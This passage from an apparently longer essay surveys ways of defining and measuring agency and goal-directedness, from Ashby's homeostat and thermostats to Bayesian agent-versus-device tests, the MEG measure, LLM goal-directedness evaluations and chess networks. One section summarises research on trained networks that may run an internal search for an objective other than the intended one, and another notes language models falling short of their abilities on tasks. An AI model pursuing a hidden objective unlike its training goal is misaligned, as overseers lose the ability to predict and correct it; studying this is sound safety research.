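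Strix Research describes a homeostat with three units in a loop, in which 1 drives 2, 2 drives 3, and 3 drives 1 in the opposite direction. If a push on unit 1 comes back to it as a push the other way, the loop can be stable. The homeostat can change only the connection from 1 to 2, while an operator sets the connection from 2 to 3. Reversing the operator's connection would make the push return in the same direction, and the needles would run to their limits. The random changes would then continue until one reversed the connection from 1 to 2, making the loop stable again. The homeostat therefore passes this test, which the thermostat fails, because it changes its own rule when its outputs have the opposite effect.

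TIME's *The Thinking Machine* reports that Ashby considered the machine the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed, and that he contrasted it with calculating machines, which only take orders. But Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) explains that he attributed the novelty in its behaviour purely to randomisation, not to any innate tendency to change itself.

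Battle used the same principle to build a small robot that had to stay within range of a light. It tried each random configuration for three seconds at a time and accepted any that lasted a full minute. Many of the accepted configurations made the robot spin on the spot, which is an easy way to keep the illumination constant. Another made it circle the light backwards about once every 6.7 seconds. A machine that accepts anything within its limits isn't choosing the best policy, so the correctness theorem doesn't cover it, though it fits the informal definition.

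Random trials can also be very slow. If 10 connections each needed the right sign, the machine would take 1,024 tries on average, or 51 minutes at three seconds a try. With 20 connections, it would take 36 days. A person who hears that the heater is wired wrongly can immediately change what they do.

Randomness isn't essential, however. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed how a controller could manage without knowing in which direction its actuator pushes. In a simple version, *x* is the distance of the controlled variable from its target and *u* is the controller's output. They obey the equation

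d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu*

where *a* and *b* are constants that the controller doesn't have, and *b* may be positive or negative but not zero. For a room, the sign of *b* determines whether a positive output heats or cools. The controller uses the rule

*u* = *k*² cos(*k*) × *x*, with d*k*/d*t* = *x*²

so *k* keeps rising for as long as *x* is away from its target. As *k* rises, the factor *k*² cos(*k*) swings between larger and larger positive and negative values, and the controller tries pushing harder in each direction in turn.

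To see why this works, multiply the first equation by *x*, replace *x*² with d*k*/d*t*, and integrate. The result is

*x*²/2 = constant + *ak* + *b*(*k*² sin *k* + 2*k* cos *k* − 2 sin *k*)

If *k* grew without limit, the term *bk*² sin *k* would eventually outweigh all the others and make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of *b*. The left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so *k* must level off, which it can do only if *x* settles at zero. If someone later reversed the actuator, any small error would grow and *k* would rise again until the output changed direction.

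Neither the homeostat nor Nussbaum's controller predicts the effects of its actions, so few people would call either one deliberate. Conant and Ashby complained that a thermostat can't act until an error has occurred. Similarly, the homeostat and Nussbaum's controller can't change their policy until it has failed.

Dennett's classification of agents, which MacDermott and colleagues use to grade adaptation, captures part of this difference. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a human who notices the cold puts on a coat. The homeostat seems to be Skinnerian, and a person who changes policy on hearing about the heater is at least Gregorian. The chess engine doesn't fit the classification well, because it can plan with new rules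 but can't learn from losing its queen a hundred times.

### What counts as a policy

To apply the definition to a physical object, an observer has to decide which of its properties are object-level variables and which are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who co-authored earlier work on agents' incentives, raised this difficulty in a comment on Kenton's forum summary, also called *Discovering Agents* (2022). He agreed that the idea works well once the variables have been divided, but doubted that a formal rule could divide them. The observer needs to know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world, since an action can't literally affect the policy that produced it. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen.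 He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that repetition can supply it. The paper's example is a gambler who repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. The gambler's rule for the second round depends on the arm and the reward in the first, and that reward depends on how the machine pays out. If the observer leaves out the first round's choice and reward, an arrow runs directly from the payout mechanism to the gambler's rule. The observer then merges the copies of each mechanism from the two rounds. Mechanisms are thus the things an experimenter can change for every round, and the policy is the rule the gambler settles on.

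This works for the mouse, which plays the same game many times, but less well for a person who decides once whether to heat the room before going out. Leventov added that people can reflect on a single event and change their policy immediately. When they do, object-level variables affect the mechanisms, and a model that keeps the policy fixed within each round omits that effect.

The problem is worse if a policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions, as it does for Orseau and colleagues. Nussbaum's controller then has a single fixed policy, which includes reversing its output after enough failures, so it never adapts. It passes the test only if the observer treats *k* as part of the policy instead of as a record of what has happened, so the same device can pass or fail depending on the observer's choice.

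Everitt also conceded, in the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thought the main benefit was that the experiment could be done in principle, which helps make philosophical arguments precise. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the later journal version, limits the claim to discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

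Everitt replied to Carey's examples that humans would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved under other conditions. In his view, a reflex therefore reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He wanted to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He thought a human would qualify, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't. He described these ideas as half-developed. Such a distinction would separate the person from the thermostat, but perhaps not from the homeostat, which also adapts without anyone redesigning it.

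## Whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a rule

Finding out whether a system would adapt takes experiments, but an observer often has only a record of what it did. Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to use that record. If "it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" predicts the system's actions better than a list of its responses, the observer has a reason to attribute that goal to it. In this sense, goal-directedness is how well the hypothesis that the system optimises a given utility function predicts its behaviour.

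### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the output for each input. An agent description gives a utility function, and the observer works out which actions would serve it best.

The observer doesn't know the right rule or the right goal in advance, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates. Candidates that predict well gain weight as the record grows. Let *M*(device) and *M*(agent) be the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the actions that the observer saw. If the two kinds of description start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

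*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(device) + *M*(agent))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule could depend on the contents of the cell ahead (six possibilities) and the triangle's last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there were 4²⁴ fixed rules, about 280 trillion, but only four goals, one for each balloon. Neither hypothesis required perfect behaviour. An agent took a best step with probability 1 − *ε* and some other step with probability *ε*, and the mixture averaged over different values of *ε*, so a triangle that made mistakes could still be classified as an agent.

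They reported negative log likelihoods, which are −ln of the probability that each mixture assigned to the whole path. A lower figure means a better prediction, and a difference of *x* between the two corresponds to odds of e^*x* to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
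| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds for wall-following come from its two likelihoods. The posterior probability printed beside them in the paper implies lower odds, about 31 million to 1, but also favours a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's path without any goal, though an observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The trip to the blue balloon, though inefficient, still looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a rule that responds only to the next cell would seldom get there.

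Both mixtures predicted the random path worse than a guess that gave each of the four moves equal probability, which would have scored 138.6. The formula still gives odds of 12 to 1 in favour of a device because it has no option for "neither".

The results also depend on which rules count as devices. These devices respond only to the cell in front, whereas the agent hypotheses use a map of the whole grid. A rule that used the triangle's position could have specified the route to the magenta balloon. But it would have needed responses for many more situations, and the mixture would have had to learn each one from the record.

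In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues weight each description by 2^(−length in bits), so a longer description starts with less weight. But a device's program can include a planner and a goal, so it need only be longer than the agent description by at most the planner's length. That length limits how strongly any record of behaviour can favour an agent. If the weights also penalise computing time, the penalty applies to a device's planning but not to an agent's, and everything may then look like an agent. They propose penalising goals more heavily by doubling the length in the exponent. The verdict in a close case can therefore depend on how heavily the observer penalises planning.

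### The thermostat and the game player

A thermostat is a close case because its rule and its goal take about the same number of bits to write down. Suppose the rule "if it is too cold, heat" takes 20 bits and the goal "keep the room near the setting" takes 22. The rule then starts with four times the weight. If both predict every switch correctly, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of the rule after a year of readings, and more observation won't change them.

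The goal and the rule can predict different behaviour if the thermostat leaves the heater as it is between two thresholds. If the goal is only to keep the room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, on and off are equally good while the temperature is between the thresholds, so the goal gives each a probability of one half. The rule predicts the right setting with certainty. Each such reading therefore doubles the odds in favour of the rule, and 20 of them multiply the odds by about a million. Adding the aim of avoiding wear on the switch can improve the goal's predictions, but it makes the goal longer.

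A strong game player is a much clearer case, even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The same reasoning applies to a frozen chess network. Suppose it has 10 million 16-bit weights, which take 160 million bits to list, and it chooses the best of 32 moves 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the rest. An observer who knows the goal and can identify the best move needs about 1.7 bits per move to record what the network played. Listing the weights would become the shorter description only after about 93 million moves, or more than two million games. So the network counts as an agent by this criterion, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test because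 it wouldn't adapt to a new rule. A table of good moves would also count, because a short goal can summarise a long list of responses even if nothing inside the system considers that goal.

The calculation also assumes that the observer can find the best moves. Orseau and colleagues could solve their grid exactly for each balloon, but nobody can do that for chess, so an observer would have to rely on a stronger engine.

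Deliberating people pose a different problem because they change their minds. One of the triangle's paths headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. A mixture of agents with fixed goals scored 92.14 on this path, against 64.49 for devices (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device by odds of about a trillion to 1. When the agents could change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, their score fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent instead.

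This works when the goal rarely changes. At step 100, encoding a change takes about 6.7 bits, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. Someone who wants warmth on Monday, a lower bill on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday because they will be out would require that many bits every day, while recording whether the heater was on takes one bit, so a list of heater states would be a shorter description than a sequence of goals. Their behaviour becomes compressible again only if the observer finds a single utility function that covers comfort, cost and plans, and has a record of fuel prices and appointments.

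### Small choices and accidental successes

One of the two objections that Kenton and colleagues raise to this approach is that there may be nothing to compress. A system that makes a single on-off choice has only two possible policies, and one bit is enough to specify which one it follows. A statement of its goal can't be much shorter than that, even if the system considered the choice carefully. A long record of choices in varied circumstances would meet this objection, but not every system produces one.

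Their other objection is that the method may mistake an accidental success, such as the rock in the pipe, for agency. Suppose an observer treats the rock's size as its output and distinguishes 1,024 sizes, so that stating the size takes 10 bits. If the observer already has a description of the pipe, adding the goal "it blocks the flow" might take only 6 bits. The goal then predicts the size using 4 fewer bits than the rule, so the method puts the odds that the rock is an agent at 16 to 1.

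Orseau and colleagues argue that the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola instead of some other path, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. This argument doesn't exclude the rock in the pipe, which has no such path to explain. If an observer insisted that the rock has only one possible output, both mixtures would predict that output with certainty, so the probability that the rock is an agent would stay at its starting value of one half.

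### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest between rules and goals with a comparison against chance. They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than an even guess among the available actions does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy *π* and a utility function *U*,

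MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *q* of E[Σ (log₂ *q*(*a* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*))]

- The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E averages over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows *π*.
- *a* is the action taken, *s* is what the system observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of actions available.
- *q* is a prediction of the system's behaviour, based on the hypothesis that it optimises *U* with some degree of competence.

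The predictions come from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond what one has reason to believe. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, *q* is the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this gives

*q*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β* × E[*U* | *a*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* × E[*U* | *a*′, *s*])

where the sum covers every available action *a*′. The number *β* expresses competence. At *β* = 0 every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows the best action approaches certainty. The observer chooses the value of *β* that predicts the system best, so a system doesn't have to be optimal to be goal-directed.

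MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or right. If it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of log₂ *q* is then −0.72, compared with −1 for an even guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. They use natural logarithms, which give a score of 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

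The same calculation works for a heater switch or a chess move. In this table, exactly one option is best each time, and any errors are spread evenly over the others:

| Decision | Options | Errors | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on or off | 2 | None | 1 |
| Heater on or off | 2 | 10% | 0.531 |
| Heater on or off | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Heater on or off | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Chess move | 32 | None | 5 |
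| Chess move | 32 | 10% | 4.04 |

With a 10% error rate, the heater controller loses 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of an event with a 10% probability. The engine loses 0.5 bits more because, when it makes an error, the observer also has to guess which of the 31 other moves it played.

The engine's 5 bits mean that its choice would be harder to match by luck than the thermostat's, but they aren't evidence that it wants to win more than the thermostat "wants" a warm room, or that it thinks before moving. An engine that searches and a table that stores the same moves both score 5 bits. So would a thermostat with 32 power settings if it always chose the only correct one. As with optimisation power, the bits add up over decisions, so 200 faultless on-off choices score as many bits as 40 perfect chess moves. If we divide each score by the highest possible score for that decision, a faultless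 thermostat and a faultless engine both get 1, so the engine no longer ranks higher.

The thermostat scores a bit only for temperature readings at which its choice affects the goal. Between its thresholds, on and off serve the goal of staying within the range equally well, so the goal predicts the thermostat's choice no better than chance and the score for that reading is zero.

### What the measure guarantees

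MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties, one of which is that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, leaves the score unchanged. Earlier attempts to replace optimisation power with a utility-based measure had trouble meeting this condition. MEG meets it because *β* adjusts to compensate. If *β* were fixed, doubling every utility would make the mouse appear more goal-directed.

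The number can also be negative, which reverses every preference. A thermostat that heats a room whenever it is warm and never when it is cold therefore scores as highly as a working thermostat, as the fourth row of the table shows. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random ones.

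The minimum score is zero, for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. The maximum is the sum of log₂ *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options in each decision, for a policy that is the only best or the only worst one. The score is also zero if a system's actions can't affect the utility, or if the system has only one available action, like a rock. But if the observer treats the rock's size as a decision with 1,024 options, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores 10 bits. The measure therefore doesn't solve the problem of accidental success by itself.

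An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The observer chooses target variables, such as temperature or fuel use, and considers every utility function defined on them. The targets can include things the system observes but can't change. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this is necessary for agents that follow instructions, because their goal differs from one instruction to the next. The same applies to the person with the heater. Their choices on days at home and days out may cancel out and look random if temperature is the only target, but may be perfectly predictable if the targets also include whether they will be at home.

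Another theorem limits what such a search can establish. If a system affects one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variable as towards the farther one. A thermostat that affects the occupants' comfort only through the temperature will always score at least as high for temperature as for comfort. MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this, because evidence of a long-term goal should already show up in nearer effects. But the score can't show which of the two variables the system ultimately aims at.

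In a small gridworld where wind sometimes blew an agent towards a cliff, an agent that took random steps 10% of the time scored 2.4 on the measure for its intended goal, and one that took them 70% of the time scored 0.003. A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies could now succeed and success was weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. It rose slightly, to 18.9, with a fourth square. When the measure was applied to the best-fitting goal instead, the scores stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the real one did.

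The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the choice of variables. Any policy that always responds to a given situation in the same way counts as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target variables. Leaving out the variable that the system actually pursues, however, makes the score misleadingly low. They therefore interpret the score as the evidence of goals that a given set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't imply that the system has no goals.

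MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the score covers only the circumstances in which the system operates. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. A thermostat and a person who both heat cold rooms get the same score until something unusual happens to the heater. They suggest that combining the measure with Kenton and colleagues' interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the recorded behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

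### Comparing typical policies instead of candidate goals

Computing MEG requires running different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for large problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something easier to compute. They consider two procedures for producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the second procedure to its probability under the first. In a stricter version, only a few states carry a reward, so acting well requires looking further ahead.

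The observer no longer has to guess the goal, since the test is whether a policy looks like the result of optimising something. Xu and Rivera estimated the ratio by generating 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and training a classifier to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. A thermostat succeeds by keeping a room's temperature steady, so a classifier that relies on this feature might well underrate it, along with any other system whose goal is to prevent change.

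### Unreachable goals, vague goals and other agents

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern goals that a system can't affect. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good, so searching desperately is no better than wandering. A stone that craves cheese can't move at all. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

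MEG gives all three a score of zero, because the available actions make no difference to the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but reply that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it can be. They consider these technical problems easy to address. If the score measures evidence, a zero only means that this environment can't provide any. This answer is less satisfying in the case of someone who keeps flipping the switch of a heater they don't know is broken. They are trying to warm the room, but MEG gives them zero when the heater is modelled as broken.

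Deciding how precisely to specify the goal is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow, or if someone offered it the protein separately? Each added condition turns one goal into a slightly different one, and a record of behaviour in which the condition never varied can't distinguish them. Similarly, a thermostat's goal may be 20 °C in the room, 20 °C on the wall where its sensor is, or merely a sensor reading of 20.

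Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, warming the sensor with a candle would show that the thermostat responds to the temperature at the sensor. But the possible distinctions are endless, and Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to settle them all in advance would be impractical outside toy examples. A defender of the measure can reply that an observer needs to distinguish only those goals that predict different behaviour in the situations of interest. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to predict a thermostat, but weaker if the aim is to find out what a system would do in a situation nobody has considered.

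Their third group of objections arises because MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese and each watches the other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or just didn't smell the cheese. The best move for each depends on the other's policy, so a goal alone no longer determines what behaviour to expect. The same is true of two people who share a heater and split the bill, since each may leave it off in the hope that the other will pay.

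Game theory offers models for such cases. One approach is to find policies that are best responses to each other, and another is to have each agent form beliefs about how the other reasons. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the calculations grow exponentially, or require each agent to model the other's model of itself without end. These are serious practical problems with computation, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure. In simpler cases, such as an engine playing an opponent whose style is fixed and known, the observer can treat the opponent as part of the environment.

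Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own probability subjective and let it depend on the observer's background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of several interacting agents, though they recognise that a simulation based on how people use AI today may soon be outdated.

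### Ability and willingness

A system can behave unlike an optimiser because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

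where "actual" is the system's average result, "random" is the average result of random actions, and "attainable" is the best average result possible for a system with the same capabilities. A score of 1 means that the system does its best, even if its best is poor.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could take as many noisy measurements of each block as it liked. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors there to simulate which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured as carefully while building. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's real ones 17 cm, the model would score 2/3, because its towers were 2 cm taller than random and the simulated ones were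 3 cm taller.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The goal-directedness score also differed from task performance. On a task of planning and building two towers, those two models made mistakes but scored close to 1, because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

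The models might have lost track in a longer task. To check, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. But attributing the remaining shortfall to unwillingness assumes that the model can work out how the subtasks fit together, and that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. The models may also have been pursuing other goals from their training, such as finishing quickly.

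By this formula, the thermostat is perfectly goal-directed. If a random policy adds anything from 0 to 12 degrees of heat with equal probability, it brings the room to 20 °C in 1 case out of 16. The thermostat does so in 13, the most its heater allows, so it scores 1. A weaker heater wouldn't lower the score, because the best attainable result would fall too. This corrects a fault of optimisation power, but the thermostat scores 1 only because it can't do less than its best. Suppose a person heats the room just as well on half the days, chosen regardless of the weather, and leaves the heater off on the others. They reach 20 °C in 7 cases out of 16 on average and score 0.5, even if they had good reasons each time. The measure shows that they held back, but not whether they were lazy or had decided that something else mattered more.

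An agent's errors can also be evidence of its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid. It chose the best step less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, which is consistent with limited ability. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key on 17% of its trips, and 75% of its mistaken steps led towards the key. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' grid err at random, and under that assumption these steps would count as noise.

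Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and found that the model's steps were broadly consistent with this map. A step that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the model's map, but an observer can't check this from the path alone.

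## Search through options before acting

The path a language model takes through a grid doesn't show whether the model compared several routes first. An observer has to examine the process that produces the action to find out. A chess engine chooses its moves by search, which means generating several options, scoring each one and acting on the best one found.

### A two-move game tree

Suppose an engine considers three moves and three replies to each. It scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, so +1 means the engine is a pawn ahead. The standard method, minimax, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Each move therefore gets the lowest score among its replies, and the engine plays the move with the highest score.

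| Engine's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | +1 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| Queen takes pawn | −8 | skipped | skipped | −8 or less |
| Rook move | +3 | +2 | +5 | +2 |

The engine first finds that the knight move is worth +1. It then examines taking a pawn with its queen, but the first reply it checks captures the queen and leaves the engine eight pawns behind. The opponent can always choose that reply, so the queen move can't be worth more than −8. The knight move is already better, so the engine skips the other two replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, avoids two of the nine evaluations here and never changes what the best move is worth. The engine then plays the rook move.

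The number of possible positions grows quickly as an engine looks further ahead. With 32 legal moves at every turn, two moves by each side lead to about a million positions. Pruning reduces this to 2,047 if the engine always examines the best moves first. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine at the time, as relying on alpha-beta pruning and on an evaluation function that now includes a neural network.

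A thermostat at 17 °C compares the reading with a threshold and switches the heater on, without predicting what the temperature would be if it left the heater off. A controller could instead predict 18 °C with the heater on and 16 °C with it off, and choose the option closer to the 20 °C target. This controller would switch the heater at much the same readings as an ordinary thermostat, but it would be searching, if only between two options. If someone updated its model so that the heater cools the room, its predictions would change and so would its choice.

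### Optimisers defined by their internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves.

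A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm, so the optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Kenton and colleagues also hold that such objects suit their purpose because of their makers, but they count the object and its maker together as an agent. Hubinger and colleagues count only the maker as the optimiser. They accept that one can attribute an objective even to a brick or a bottle cap, but a bottle cap's objective may be only to behave like a bottle cap, which isn't useful to know.

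The rock fails this test because it has neither a search nor an objective. The thermostat has an explicit objective, the setting on its dial, but does not search. The chess engine has both, as does a person weighing the cost of fuel against comfort, though perhaps not a person who turns on the heater out of habit. The definition separates the thermostat from the engine regardless of how well either performs, but it doesn't separate the engine from the person. It also doesn't allow for degrees of optimisation, so the controller that compares two temperatures is as much an optimiser as Stockfish.

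Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with neural networks. Training is a search through possible settings of a network, and it may produce a network that runs its own search, possibly for a different objective. They compare this with evolution, which gave plants ready-made heuristics but gave humans brains that can search for new solutions and pursue aims other than spreading their genes, as people may do when they decide not to have children. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

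### Selection and control

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition. He thought people use the word "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tests many designs in a simulation, can try any option, gets a score for each, and needs only its final output to be good. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world. Each action affects which options remain, and the full result becomes clear only when it is too late to change it.

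The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but excludes control. Demski's examples show how much this leaves out:

| Example | Corrects itself by feedback | Stores a target | Has a world model | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not apparently | No | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | A simple one | Probably not |
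| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Demski describes a plant as a very complex thermostat. The plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, although no single part of it seems to represent them. He thought things become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program, which implies that a system doesn't need search to be an agent.

A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, which Demski considered the best known way to build a powerful controller. The program plays each game only once and can't take back a move. But before it moves, it tries out many moves in its model and discards most of them without consequence. One can therefore judge it both by how good its moves are according to its model and by whether it wins. A program whose model still contains an old rule about captures may choose moves that are excellent according to that model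 and lose the game.

A search can also contain a control problem. A chess engine has limited time, and each position it examines uses some of it, so the engine has to choose which position to examine next. The order can matter a lot, as alpha-beta pruning shows.

Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control exact. He considered whether selection is marked by perfect feedback on each option, but a chess engine's evaluations are only approximate, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He preferred the idea that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. But evolution is clearly a selection process, and it acts on creatures that have to survive at every stage. He ended by doubting whether the distinction sorts systems at all. It may instead describe two kinds of analysis, both needed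 for a game-playing program: looking inside a system for options, scores and plans, and assessing from outside how effective it is.

This doubt matters little for an engine like Stockfish, since anyone can read its code and find the search, but it matters more for systems in which searching is hard to distinguish from remembering.

### Perfect play from a table

An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on. With a king and rook against a king, there are at most 2 × 64³, or 524,288, combinations of piece positions and player to move. Each additional piece multiplies this number by up to 64. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, but a table for the whole game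 would be too large to build.

A program that uses a tablebase can play these endings perfectly, and a search engine with enough time may play the same moves. Whether the tablebase program is an optimiser depends on what its table contains. If the table lists the best move in each position, the program reads it out. If it lists how many moves remain until mate, the program has to look up the result of each legal move and choose the best. That counts as search, even though it looks only one move ahead. Yet the two tablebase programs play identically, and a programmer could easily convert one table into the other, so it would be strange if only one of them were an agent.

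Neither program calculates the consequences of its moves beyond the next position. The program that built the table had already calculated them, much as the thermostat's designers had already worked out when the heater should be on. Both tables would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' test if the rules changed.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Tables cover only endings, but a neural network can play whole games without an explicit search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. It then trained transformers, the type of network also used for language models, to predict these estimates from the board alone. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and played at grandmaster level against humans.

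*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives this network's rating as 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. On a separate rating list from April 2026, Stockfish is rated 3652, and Leela Chess Zero, which combines a network with search, is rated 3444. The two scales aren't directly comparable.

The network raises the same problem as the tablebase. In one version, it scores every legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one, so the program compares options without considering the opponent's replies. In another, the network predicts Stockfish's move directly. The version that scores each move has a simple search but no explicit world model, the reverse of the guided missile.

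*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* rules out memorisation as an explanation and suggests that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's calculation. The network may instead have learned a huge number of rules of thumb about what good positions look like, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

### Looking for look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) presented the first detailed evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They took the network from Leela Chess Zero and removed the external search, so that it chose each move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can alter what it stores about one square and see whether its choice of move changes.

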